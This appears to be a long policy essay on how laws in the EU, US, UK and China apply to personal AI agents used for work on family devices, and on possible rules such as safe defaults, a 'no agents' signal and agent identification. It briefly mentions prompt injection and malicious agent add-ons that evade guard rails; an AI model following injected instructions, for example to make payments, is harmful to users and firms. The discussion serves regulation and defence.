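By 2026 the SEC had disavowed its campaign against off-channel messages. In September 2024 two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from a case against Qatalyst, an investment bank that had been working on the problem for at least 16 years. They doubted that firms had "an achievable path to compliance". Their side then gained control of the commission. In its April 2026 announcement, the SEC described the 95 actions as a misallocation of resources that had identified no direct harm to investors. According to Compliance Week (2026), Uyeda told investment advisers that cases about off-channel messages alone would no longer be a priority.

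The rules themselves haven't changed, however. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a charge against the broker Arete Wealth Management, whose staff had texted customers about investments. Arete argued that the rule was too vague and cited the commissioners' own criticism, but the judge answered that "the rules say what they say". The SEC has continued to pursue that charge, although it had a chance to drop it. Its staff must now ask firms under investigation to preserve relevant messages on personal devices, including those on apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (JD Supra's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017*). FINRA has moved towards punishing individuals and in 2026 barred one person from the industry's firms for using private channels.

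The SEC may narrow its rules. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) reports that in July the SEC listed October 2026 as the expected date for proposals on both the brokers' and the advisers' rule, though few practitioners take such dates seriously. Neither proposal seems to have appeared by early December. The fund industry wants a safe harbour for firms that make an honest effort to comply. In May the Investment Company Institute's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) said compliance is nearly impossible if every missing message counts as a violation, and warned that keeping more records gives thieves more to steal.

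This history suggests that a state can influence what happens on private devices. A regulator with no access to the phones changed the policies of most of Wall Street in about three years. This worked because the firms already had a duty to keep the records, and because they were few, rich and licensed. The wholesale firm has no such duty and no regulator that reads its messages. But if a broker lets a private agent write to clients, the agent produces business messages in an account the firm can't archive. Choe and Patrone already include agents' exchanges with customers among the records firms must consider.

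Regulators fined banks for conduct that the banks couldn't see. The banks could prove that they had a policy, trained people and supplied an archiving app, but they couldn't prove that no one had texted a client. A similar rule on agents would leave employers with the same choice between accepting the risk and asking for much more access to private machines. European law might well forbid that access.

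### China's notices on OpenClaw

China is the only country where a government has reportedly told some workers what they may install on their own phones because of this kind of agent. On 11 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies had received notices about OpenClaw over the preceding days (Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026)). The fuller text is in ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). Much of what made the news rests on anonymous sources:

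| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Agencies and state firms, including the largest banks, received warnings against OpenClaw on office devices | Several people, speaking anonymously |
| Staff who had installed it had to tell their superiors, for checks and possible removal | Some of these people |
| Certain staff, including at state banks, may not install it on personal phones that use the company's network | Some of these people |
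| The ban extends to the families of military personnel | One person |
| Other notices only require approval before use | The same anonymous sources |
| Users should take specific precautions with OpenClaw | Published official guidance |

ThePrint's summary line leaves out the condition about the company's network, so the ban appears to cover personal phones generally. The condition matters because an employer that decides who may join its Wi-Fi is controlling its own network, as CloudOne Digital did with its rule on OpenClaw. A ban on military families would be quite different, since it would cover people who don't work for any of the organizations concerned and may never connect to an official system. The claim that families are covered also has the least support. Bloomberg asked two government bodies, the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, and neither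 immediately replied.

The published guidance is milder. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the industry ministry, through its vulnerability database, told users to run the latest official version, give it as few permissions as possible and limit its exposure to the internet. The ministry also advised against running it from an administrator account, turning off its logs or installing add-ons that ask for passwords. The clerk would need a second account on the family laptop to follow this advice. The central bank separately called for "prudent" use of AI in finance.

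Meanwhile, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw apps, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had launched compatible tools. The notices seem aimed more at keeping agents away from state data than at stopping the rest of the economy from trying them.

Most of the later steps on public record have been warnings. In June China's computer emergency centre, CNCERT, warned that malicious add-ons for agents could mine cryptocurrency on users' machines and expose their data (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*). In July the vulnerability database alleged that some versions of Claude Code contained a "security backdoor" that sent users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic, and it advised institutions and users to uninstall or upgrade the program (*China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding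 tool*, 2026). Alibaba had already banned its staff from using Claude Code (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*). There are no public reports of officials inspecting a home computer for OpenClaw or punishing a soldier's spouse for installing it.

Democracies have also restricted software because of where its data might go, usually by controlling the government's own equipment. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their IT systems (SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026)). A 2023 American rule went further by forbidding federal contractors to have TikTok on any equipment used for a government contract, including equipment their employees owned. An employee who did contract work on a family tablet would have had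 to remove TikTok from it, even if other family members used the app. The employee could avoid this by not using the tablet for the contract, but a soldier's family would not have that option if Bloomberg's single source is right.

### Would a company laptop settle it?

The simplest answer is to give the clerk a laptop. The firm could then forbid any program on it, scan it every hour and erase it, while the family kept OpenClaw on its own machine. An $800 laptop that lasts four years costs $200 a year, less than the clerk's $20-a-month agent. This is probably the best advice for a firm that can afford it and has staff who handle payments. The firm should also set its sign-in rules to block other computers.

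Issuing company laptops doesn't remove the question, because people keep using their own devices. The banks in the SEC's cases had given their staff computers, phones and approved ways to message clients, but staff still texted from private phones. A clerk with a company laptop can still read work mail on a phone, forward an invoice home, or connect a cloud agent to the mailbox if the firm's settings allow it. The laptop helps most when the firm also restricts access to its accounts.

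Agency workers, freelancers and staff who do a few shifts a month often get no equipment, so a rule that only company machines may sign in would end their remote work. The firm's interest in its payment system justifies strict conditions for a clerk who can pay suppliers, but imposing the same conditions on a driver who checks a rota on a phone intrudes on the driver's privacy more than the firm needs.

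Offering a laptop changes what the firm may fairly ask of those who decline it. Because the firm's machine is available, a clerk who prefers the family laptop can refuse to enrol it without losing anything, which is the condition European regulators set for consent. Even if the clerk agrees to enrol it, the clerk's partner and children haven't, so the firm should limit its tools to the work apps. In California, a clerk who turns down a suitable company laptop would also find it harder to argue that the cost of using the family one was a necessary expense.

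## Which existing laws apply to an agent that a person runs at home?

A firm can be responsible for what happens on the clerk's family laptop even if it is not allowed to search the laptop. The clerk and the company that makes the agent can be responsible too. Most of the laws involved depend on what the clerk is using the agent for, not on who owns the laptop, so different laws may apply when the clerk stops planning a holiday and starts entering supplier invoices.

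### Personal use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with Dots. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. A clerk who asks a dot to plan a holiday is therefore not a deployer. Article 2(10), reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also lifts the obligations of individuals whose use of AI is purely personal and non-professional.

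Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the exclusion covers only users acting in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional, and any occupational activity counts as professional. Someone entering the firm's invoices is therefore not excluded, even if they do it on a Sunday, on the family laptop and through a private subscription.

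The exclusion also covers only the user. The Commission gives the example of someone who makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card. That person doesn't have to label it, but the company that supplies the AI system must still mark the image as AI-generated in a form that software can read.

### Who is the deployer of a private agent at work?

Whether a firm is the deployer of an agent depends on the words "under its authority". The Commission interprets them to mean taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. Technical control isn't necessary, so a firm can be the deployer of an agent on a laptop it can't configure.

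If the owner of the wholesale firm has told the clerk to use whatever AI gets the invoices done, the firm is the deployer. The clerk isn't, because the Commission doesn't treat employees who act under an organisation's instructions and control as separate deployers. The same applies to a freelancer working on the firm's behalf and under its control.

The case is harder when the firm doesn't know about the agent. The clerk has chosen the agent, the account and the task, and the firm has decided nothing, so on the Commission's reading the clerk seems to be the deployer. In a comparable example in the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency, and has no say in whether the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exempt employees from being deployers when they act "within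 the procedures and under the control" of their employer, but that hardly describes a clerk who is breaking the firm's ban.

There is a case for holding the firm responsible anyway, because the clerk is doing the firm's work with the firm's data, and the firm benefits. If ignorance kept an employer outside the Act, employers would also have a reason not to ask what their staff use. But it's hard to see how a firm could supervise a system it doesn't know about, and the Commission's definition requires a decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the deployer as "generally, the organisation using the technology". That works well for tools an organisation has bought, but it doesn't settle whether the firm is using this one.

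If the firm sees ChatGPT in the list of apps connected to the clerk's mailbox and lets the arrangement continue, it has made a decision about the agent and so probably becomes the deployer. None of this is certain, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### What the deployer would have to do

The deployer has very few duties when the agent handles invoices. One concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Until this summer, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, now requires them only to "take measures to support" it. A small firm could probably comply with a short briefing on which tasks staff may give to an agent. If the clerk is the deployer, the duty requires nothing,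 because the clerk has no staff. A firm that already uses another AI system, such as a licensed Copilot, is a deployer of that system and should be training the clerk anyway.

Deployers must also label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. These duties don't arise from entering invoices.

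The provider has a separate duty that affects agents more directly. If a system deals directly with people, the provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If a dot writes to a supplier by itself to ask for a missing invoice, OpenAI must have designed it so that the supplier's staff can tell it is AI. If the clerk reviews the draft and sends it, that duty doesn't apply. The Commission also excludes exchanges between machines that aren't meant to reach a person, so an agent filling in a form on an invoicing service would not normally have to identify itself under this rule.

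The duties become much heavier if the clerk uses the agent for work the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the maker's instructions and assign someone competent to oversee them. According to Data Protection Report, creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs can turn the organisation from a deployer into a provider. A human check at the end doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class. A clerk who built a routine in a private agent to rank applicants could therefore bring the software that had been entering invoices under the Act's high-risk rules. It is less clear whether a single request to compare two CVs would do so.

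Those rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates below come from the amending regulation and the timelines in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
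| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the AI literacy duty, which has been weaker since July 2026 | A briefing for staff, if the firm is a deployer |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | Mainly binds the agent's maker |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated output by systems that were on the market before August, and a ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | Mainly binds the agent's maker |
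| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Only if the agent does such work |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | None |

The amendment also settled that the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does for Dots. National authorities supervise other deployers, such as the wholesale firm, and would normally supervise a system that combines one company's software with another's model.

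OpenClaw is partly outside the Act. Free and open-source AI systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency duties, which would cover an assistant that writes to people. But those duties don't apply to open-source components that aren't themselves AI systems. OpenClaw does nothing until its user connects a model, so its developers could argue that they publish a component and that whoever runs it assembles the system.

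### When the GDPR's household exemption ends

The GDPR doesn't apply when a person processes personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A clerk may therefore let an agent read emails from friends without needing a legal ground or having to answer their formal requests about their data. The GDPR still applies to the company whose service the clerk uses, such as OpenAI or Meta, so the company has duties towards the friends.

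The Court of Justice interprets the household exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a man who put a camera on his family home after attacks on it was not engaged in purely personal or household activity, because the camera also filmed the public footpath. The GDPR's introductory text describes exempt activity as having no connection to professional or commercial activity. An agent that reads work mail has such a connection, so the exemption doesn't cover that use, whoever owns the laptop.

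Only some of the information in the invoices is personal data. A sole trader's name and address are, and so is a complaint from a named customer, but a limited company's name and bank details usually aren't.

The GDPR puts the main responsibility on the controller, the party that determines why and how to process the data. The firm is ordinarily the controller of its customers' and suppliers' data, and an employee who handles that data to do the job isn't a separate controller. The clerk's agent complicates this because the clerk chose to send the data to another company, and choosing recipients is normally the controller's decision. An employee who used customer data for private ends, such as starting a rival business, would become a controller. The clerk only wanted to finish the firm's work, so a regulator would probably still go to the firm first.

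A firm can be responsible for data it doesn't hold. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes while preaching from door to door, the Court of Justice held that the religious community could be a controller jointly with its members because it had organised and encouraged the preaching, even though it might never see the notes. An employer organises its clerk's work at least as closely, though it may not have encouraged the clerk to use the agent.

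A rule against private agents wouldn't necessarily protect the firm. In *juris* (2024), a German company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, and it blamed someone who hadn't followed its instructions. The Court of Justice held that a controller can't escape liability for damages merely by pointing to the failure of a person acting under its authority. The Court allows fines only if the controller acted intentionally or negligently. A firm that had blocked outside apps and trained its staff would have a better defence than one that had sent a single email about AI.

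The legal role of the agent's maker also depends on the account. On a business plan, the maker is typically a processor, which handles data on the firm's instructions under a contract that the GDPR requires. It is typically a controller on a personal plan, using the data for its own purposes, which can include training its models. In that case, the clerk has passed customer data to another controller without a contract between that company and the firm, and perhaps to a server outside the EU, which requires further safeguards.

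In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority reported several data breach notifications about employees who had entered personal data into AI chatbots. In one case, someone at a doctors' practice had entered patients' medical data against the practice's rules. A firm that discovers such a breach must notify the authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An agent makes that risk harder to assess, because the employee may not know which messages the agent opened.

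The AI Act and the GDPR can therefore assign responsibility to different parties. If the clerk secretly uses a private agent, the clerk is probably the deployer under the AI Act, with almost no duties, while the firm is probably still the controller under the GDPR, with many.

### Security duties for the agent's maker

The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 EU law on the security of products with digital elements, which include connected devices and software. It applies to the manufacturer, so it doesn't matter whether the clerk uses the product for work or who owns the laptop.

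The reporting duties came first, on 11 September 2026. According to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on sale, so it would apply today if attackers were using a flaw in the ChatGPT desktop app to take over users' machines.

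The clerk might then receive a warning, but the wholesale firm would not, because it isn't the user. The clerk would have to pass the warning on.

The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products in a secure default configuration and without known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Secure defaults could be valuable on a home computer, where no IT department changes the settings.

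The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, and it is unclear how these duties apply to it. Attackers can exploit this weakness and every maker knows about it, so it looks like a known exploitable flaw. But no maker can yet remove it completely, and a strict reading would keep nearly every agent that reads email off the market. Regulators will probably look at how well a maker limits the damage, for example by restricting what an agent may do after it reads a stranger's message.

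The Act covers cloud agents only in part. It covers a maker's servers when a product depends on them, as Muse's phone app depends on Meta's. It generally doesn't cover an online service that people use only through a web page, although other EU security rules may. The Commission published guidance on these limits on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the guidance is not binding but that the authorities enforcing the Act will probably use it.

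Free and open-source software is generally outside the Act unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, as Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* explains. Charging for the program is the plainest example, but earning money from related services can also count. Three groups around OpenClaw would be in different positions:

- Volunteers who contribute code, and people like the clerk who run it at home, have no duties as manufacturers.
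- A foundation or similar body that supports the project over the long term, for software that others use commercially, may be an "open-source software steward". It needs a security policy and has limited reporting duties, but regulators can't fine it.
- A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw is a manufacturer with the full set of duties, including checking the open-source parts it uses.

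The law therefore gives the least protection to someone who downloads the free version, which is also the version the firm is least able to control.

Unlike the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will let people claim compensation for some losses. It covers software, including cloud software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for destroyed data only if they didn't use the data professionally, and a company can't claim at all. If a defective agent deleted the family's photographs and the firm's invoices from the laptop, the clerk could seek compensation only for the photographs. The firm would have to rely on contract or national liability law, and it has no contract with the maker.

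### Consumer agents in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act or the GDPR. The main federal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can act against a company that exaggerates its agent's safeguards or breaks a promise about data. In 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to use customers' data for training could be unfair or deceptive.

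The FTC has also acted on behalf of small businesses. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, alleging that the company had misled buyers, many of them small businesses, about earnings, refunds and what its conversational AI could do. If a maker deceived the clerk about what a personal agent does with mail, the FTC could take action against the maker whether the mail was private or the firm's. Neither the clerk nor the firm could sue under Section 5, though many state consumer laws allow private claims.

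State privacy laws differ on work data. California's covers information about employees and business contacts, but only if the organisation holding it is large enough, for example with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. It therefore covers large agent makers but probably not a small wholesale firm. Most other states' general privacy laws, such as Virginia's, exclude people acting in a commercial or employment context. A supplier's sales manager in Virginia therefore has no rights under that law over a work email that the clerk's agent sent to its maker.

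The newer state AI laws mostly concern other uses. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI that makes important decisions about people, such as hiring, but then postponed its start date. California has had rules on companion chatbots since January 2026. Another California law, AB 316, took effect the same month and is more relevant to agents. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a supplier sued over a misdirected payment, the agent's maker, the firm and the clerk would all be barred from making that argument, but they could still argue that they hadn't caused the loss or couldn't have foreseen it.

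Older laws deal with software that acts for people. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. An order that the clerk's agent places for the firm could therefore bind the firm if the clerk had authority to order goods or the firm had led the supplier to believe the clerk did.

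The difference between private and business use is clearer with payments. Federal rules limit what consumers lose from unauthorised electronic transfers, but they cover only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so they don't protect the firm's account. Even if the clerk gave an agent the login to their own account, the bank could argue that the clerk had authorised the agent's payments until they told the bank to stop them. The rules date from long before AI agents, and it isn't clear how they apply when an injected instruction misleads the agent.

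The August 2026 ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity didn't decide who is responsible to an employer or a customer when an agent mishandles their data.

### The United Kingdom

The UK relies mostly on its existing consumer and data protection law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. The summary page warns them that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover.

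The guidance wasn't written for a clerk's personal agent, but the principle could still affect the firm. If the agent answered a customer's complaint with false information about refunds, the customer would still have dealt with the firm. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* explains that consumer law applies whether or not a human made the decision. The firm would struggle to argue that the reply wasn't its own because the agent ran on a private subscription.

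The clerk is also a customer of the agent's maker. UK law defines a consumer as someone acting "wholly or mainly" outside their trade, business, craft or profession, a looser test than the AI Act's "purely personal". A clerk who uses an agent mainly for holidays and private mail keeps consumer rights against the maker even if they also use it to enter some invoices. Those rights include a remedy if faulty digital content damages the consumer's own device or files and the maker didn't take reasonable care. They don't cover the firm's files.

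UK data protection law still closely follows the GDPR, including the household exemption. The leading case on an employer's liability for its staff is *Morrisons* (2020), in which an employee put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket wasn't liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta, but that data protection law doesn't rule out such liability in principle. The accounts clerk was trying to do the firm's job, so the firm would find it much harder to avoid liability.

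The UK has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act for software in general. Its product security rules, in force since April 2024, cover phones and smart home devices but exclude ordinary laptops. Regulators are still studying agents. TLT's *Agentic AI* reports that the competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators jointly asked for views on agents at the end of 2025.

### China

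China's Personal Information Protection Law has a household exemption much like Europe's, so it doesn't apply to individuals who handle personal information for personal or family affairs. The exemption wouldn't cover a Chinese clerk who gave customer records to a private agent, and the employer would normally be responsible for the records.

China regulates the companies behind the agents more directly. Rules in force since August 2023 apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that could identify a user. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit functions or cut them off, and report them to the authorities. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home for private use isn't offering a service to the public, so the rules apply to the company that supplies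 the model rather than to the user.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They raised penalties for companies that neglect network security and added an article on AI that commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is a statement of policy and sets no design requirements for agents. Guidance on agents, such as the industry ministry's March advice on OpenClaw, has been more specific but mostly advisory, apart from the reported notices to state bodies.

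### Whom each law binds

| Law | Whom it binds | Does it depend on who owns the device? | Does it cover work on a private machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The maker as provider; as deployer, the firm if it chose or accepted the agent, and otherwise probably the clerk | No | Yes, but entering invoices triggers very few duties |
| GDPR, and its UK version | The firm and the agent's maker; the clerk too if using the data for private ends | No | Yes, because the household exemption ends when work begins |
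| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices; non-commercial open-source developers are outside | No | Yes, because the maker's duties are the same for any use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of software and other products | In effect, because only individuals can claim | Only for the individual's private losses |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies that sell or run agents | No | Yes, if the maker acts unfairly or deceptively |
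| California's privacy law | Larger businesses, including the main agent makers | No | Yes, including data about business contacts |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | No | Yes |
| UK consumer law | Businesses that deal with consumers | Only for claims about damage to a device or files | Yes, for firms whose agents deal with consumers; the clerk's own rights last while use is mainly private |
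| China's personal information law | Organisations and individuals that handle personal data, except for personal or family affairs | No | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | No | Yes, through the maker's duties |

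## What could regulators require of consumer agents, and what would it achieve?

Few of the laws that already apply to the clerk's agent contain a rule meant for agents. Regulators published a good deal about agents in 2026, but mostly for organisations that build or deploy them. NIST launched a standards initiative for agents in February (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published that month, outlined a NIST project on identifying agents and controlling their access. The project focuses on agents that companies run for themselves and leaves individuals' agents for possible later work. The outline drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*,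 2026).

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, also wrote its framework for organisations. In May it added advice on agents supplied by third parties, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the UK, *Tech futures* gives early thoughts from the ICO, the data protection regulator. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the DRCF, a joint forum of regulators, warns that it doesn't indicate policy. The CMA comes closest to the clerk's situation in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), but it rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation". The European Commission has mostly spent the year explaining the AI Act.

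China has gone furthest. On 8 May, three government bodies issued policy opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. On 1 July, the standards committee TC260 issued a security guideline. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as guidance for both individuals and organisations, but Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* mentions only organisations.

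A regulator who wanted binding rules for consumer agents could borrow from this work, and from older rules on privacy signals and connected devices.

### Safe defaults

The simplest rule would make companies ship agent features switched off, as Microsoft already does with its workspace setting in Windows.

Defaults can matter a great deal. Until April 2021, an iPhone app could read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies follow a person from app to app, unless the owner had turned this off in settings, which most hadn't. Since then, each app has had to ask permission, and analytics companies' estimates of the share of people who agree range from about a quarter to just under half. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow the user, was off by default in most browsers. In November 2018, only 23% of 503 US adults said they had turned it on, according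 to DuckDuckGo's *The "Do Not Track" Setting Doesn't Stop You from Being Tracked*.

These figures probably overstate how much a default would affect agents. People notice little benefit from tracking, so they have no reason to change the default. But the clerk bought an agent to get things done, and will turn on whatever settings it needs to book the first holiday.

A narrower default might last longer. China's opinions distinguish decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. The CMA's example of a personal finance agent includes mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports a proposal by Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University that an agent suspend itself at a risky step and return control to the user. Under such a rule, the clerk's agent could fill in the payment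 form but could not submit it until the clerk turned on a separate setting for payments.

Regulators could also require that an agent's access expire by default. A Chinese research institute tested six phones with built-in agents and found that some turned off the agent's accessibility access after a task, while others left it on after hailing a ride. Microsoft lists "granular, specific and time bound" privileges among its principles for agents. If the agent's access to the clerk's mailbox expired after a day, it could still read a year of past supplier emails in that time, but it couldn't read next month's.

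The main objection is that people stop reading prompts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) warns organisations about alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked so far. It recommends short requests with the relevant context, and extra checks for unusual behaviour. Regulators would struggle to write those checks into law because what counts as unusual varies by task.

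### A "no agents" signal from the work account

No regulator appears to have proposed a signal that would let employers refuse personal agents access to work accounts on any device. The mail provider would add a line to every page of a work account, and to its sign-in response, indicating that the organisation doesn't allow outside agents there. The law would require agent makers to have their agents check for the line and stop if they find it. If a clerk asked a browser agent to go through the work mail, the agent would find the line, explain why it couldn't continue, and carry on as usual in the clerk's private mailbox in the next tab.

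The firm has no other way to do this without software on the laptop. The signal would be most useful where an agent works in the clerk's own Chrome window and the service can't tell it from the clerk. It would be less useful for files, because a downloaded invoice doesn't carry the page's signal with it. Microsoft sells employers sensitivity labels that stay with a document and that its own Copilot follows, so a standard could perhaps extend this to other makers' agents.

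Companies might not obey, given what happened to similar signals. No law required websites to honour Do Not Track. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) found that 8% of websites' privacy policies mentioned it and 23% of those clearly promised to honour it, which is fewer than 2% of all the policies. The web standards body W3C closed the group working on it in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

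Global Privacy Control (GPC) sends a similar message, and Californian law requires covered businesses that receive it to stop selling or sharing the user's data. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) lists the covered businesses as those with revenue of at least $25 million, those that sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, and those that earn half their revenue from selling such data.

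Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, crawled 11,708 sites and checked four kinds of record in which a site can note that a visitor has opted out. About a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data kept at least one such record. Of these, 44% opted the visitor out in every record they kept in December 2023, and 45% did in April 2024. If all the sites without a record ignored the Global Privacy Control signal, only about 15% of the sites that seemed to sell or share data complied. The true figure could be higher, because some sites without a record may honour the signal in a way a crawler can't see.

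Legal force therefore seems to help a lot, though most sites still appear not to comply. The comparison is rough because the 2018 study counted promises and the later one counted behaviour.

A signal for agents would be easier to police than GPC in one respect, because GPC depends on many thousands of website owners, while a dozen or so companies probably supply most consumer agents. A regulator could subscribe to all of them and test them within a week. But large companies don't always comply either. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reports that the auditing firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian address with GPC turned on. Google still tracked the visitor in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. All three also make agents. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft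 said some of its cookies are necessary for operations. The audit looked for cookies, and their presence doesn't prove that a company sold or shared any data.

The incentives are different for agents. Honouring GPC costs these companies advertising income, while honouring an employer's signal would somewhat reduce use by people who mostly pay a flat subscription. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also want to sell business plans to the employers who would send the signal.

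### Mandatory identification

Under the second kind of signal, the agent would have to identify itself. Makers can already sign their agents' requests, but nothing obliges them to. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a set of standard lines that an agent would add to each web request, much as a browser already names itself. These lines would give the agent's name and version, whom it represents, its purpose, a token proving that the user delegated the task, and a class that determines how many requests it may make. A website could then allow some actions and refuse others. For example, the invoicing service might let a declared agent read invoices but not change bank details.

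IMDA advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, tie it to a person or department, and record whether it is acting for somebody. It also says users shouldn't be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. China's opinions propose exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities.

If all agents declared themselves, the firm could see in the invoicing service's records which entries the clerk typed and which an agent made, instead of having to guess from thirty invoices being entered in four minutes. The declared purpose would be less reliable. *Towards an Agent-First Web* suggests "personal-use" as one possible value, and an agent on a private subscription might well send that while entering the firm's invoices, because nobody had told it the work was for the firm.

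Verification is the technical difficulty. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that one established way of giving software a verifiable identity depends on controlling the machines it runs on. But an agent on a family laptop has to prove its identity to outsiders who can't see the laptop, and nobody vouches for that machine. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no technical standard that covers a delegated permission from beginning to end.

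An early case in China suggests that services will block agents they can't recognise. In December 2025 ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system, where it could read the screen and tap like a person. Banks could not tell its actions from the customer's. According to Sacks, many of China's biggest apps blocked it within days, including WeChat, Alipay and the shopping site Taobao. They cited security, while the phone's defenders accused them of protecting their traffic. Both explanations may be true. An agent that always identifies itself is easier to block, so its maker loses customers to rivals whose agents don't. This is the strongest objection to identification, unless the law also limits the reasons a service may refuse an agent.

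### Surveillance and shutting out competitors

A "no agents" signal travels from the account to the agent and needs no reply. If regulators also required agents to report each refusal to the employer, the signal would become a monitoring tool. On a shared laptop, the employer could then receive a report because an employee's partner had used an agent while the work mail was open. A rule could avoid this by forbidding agents to report back.

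Requiring agents to identify themselves carries more risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each copy of an agent its own lasting identifier. Inside a company, this makes failures traceable. But if the clerk's agent sent the same identifier to the invoicing service, a pharmacy and a dating site, those companies could link the visits, and the clerk could not delete the identifier as they could a cookie. Similarly, according to PPC Land's *Explaining DNT*, Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari in 2019 because an unusual setting helped trackers recognise a browser. A better standard would publicly name only the agent's maker and give each service a different identifier for the user.

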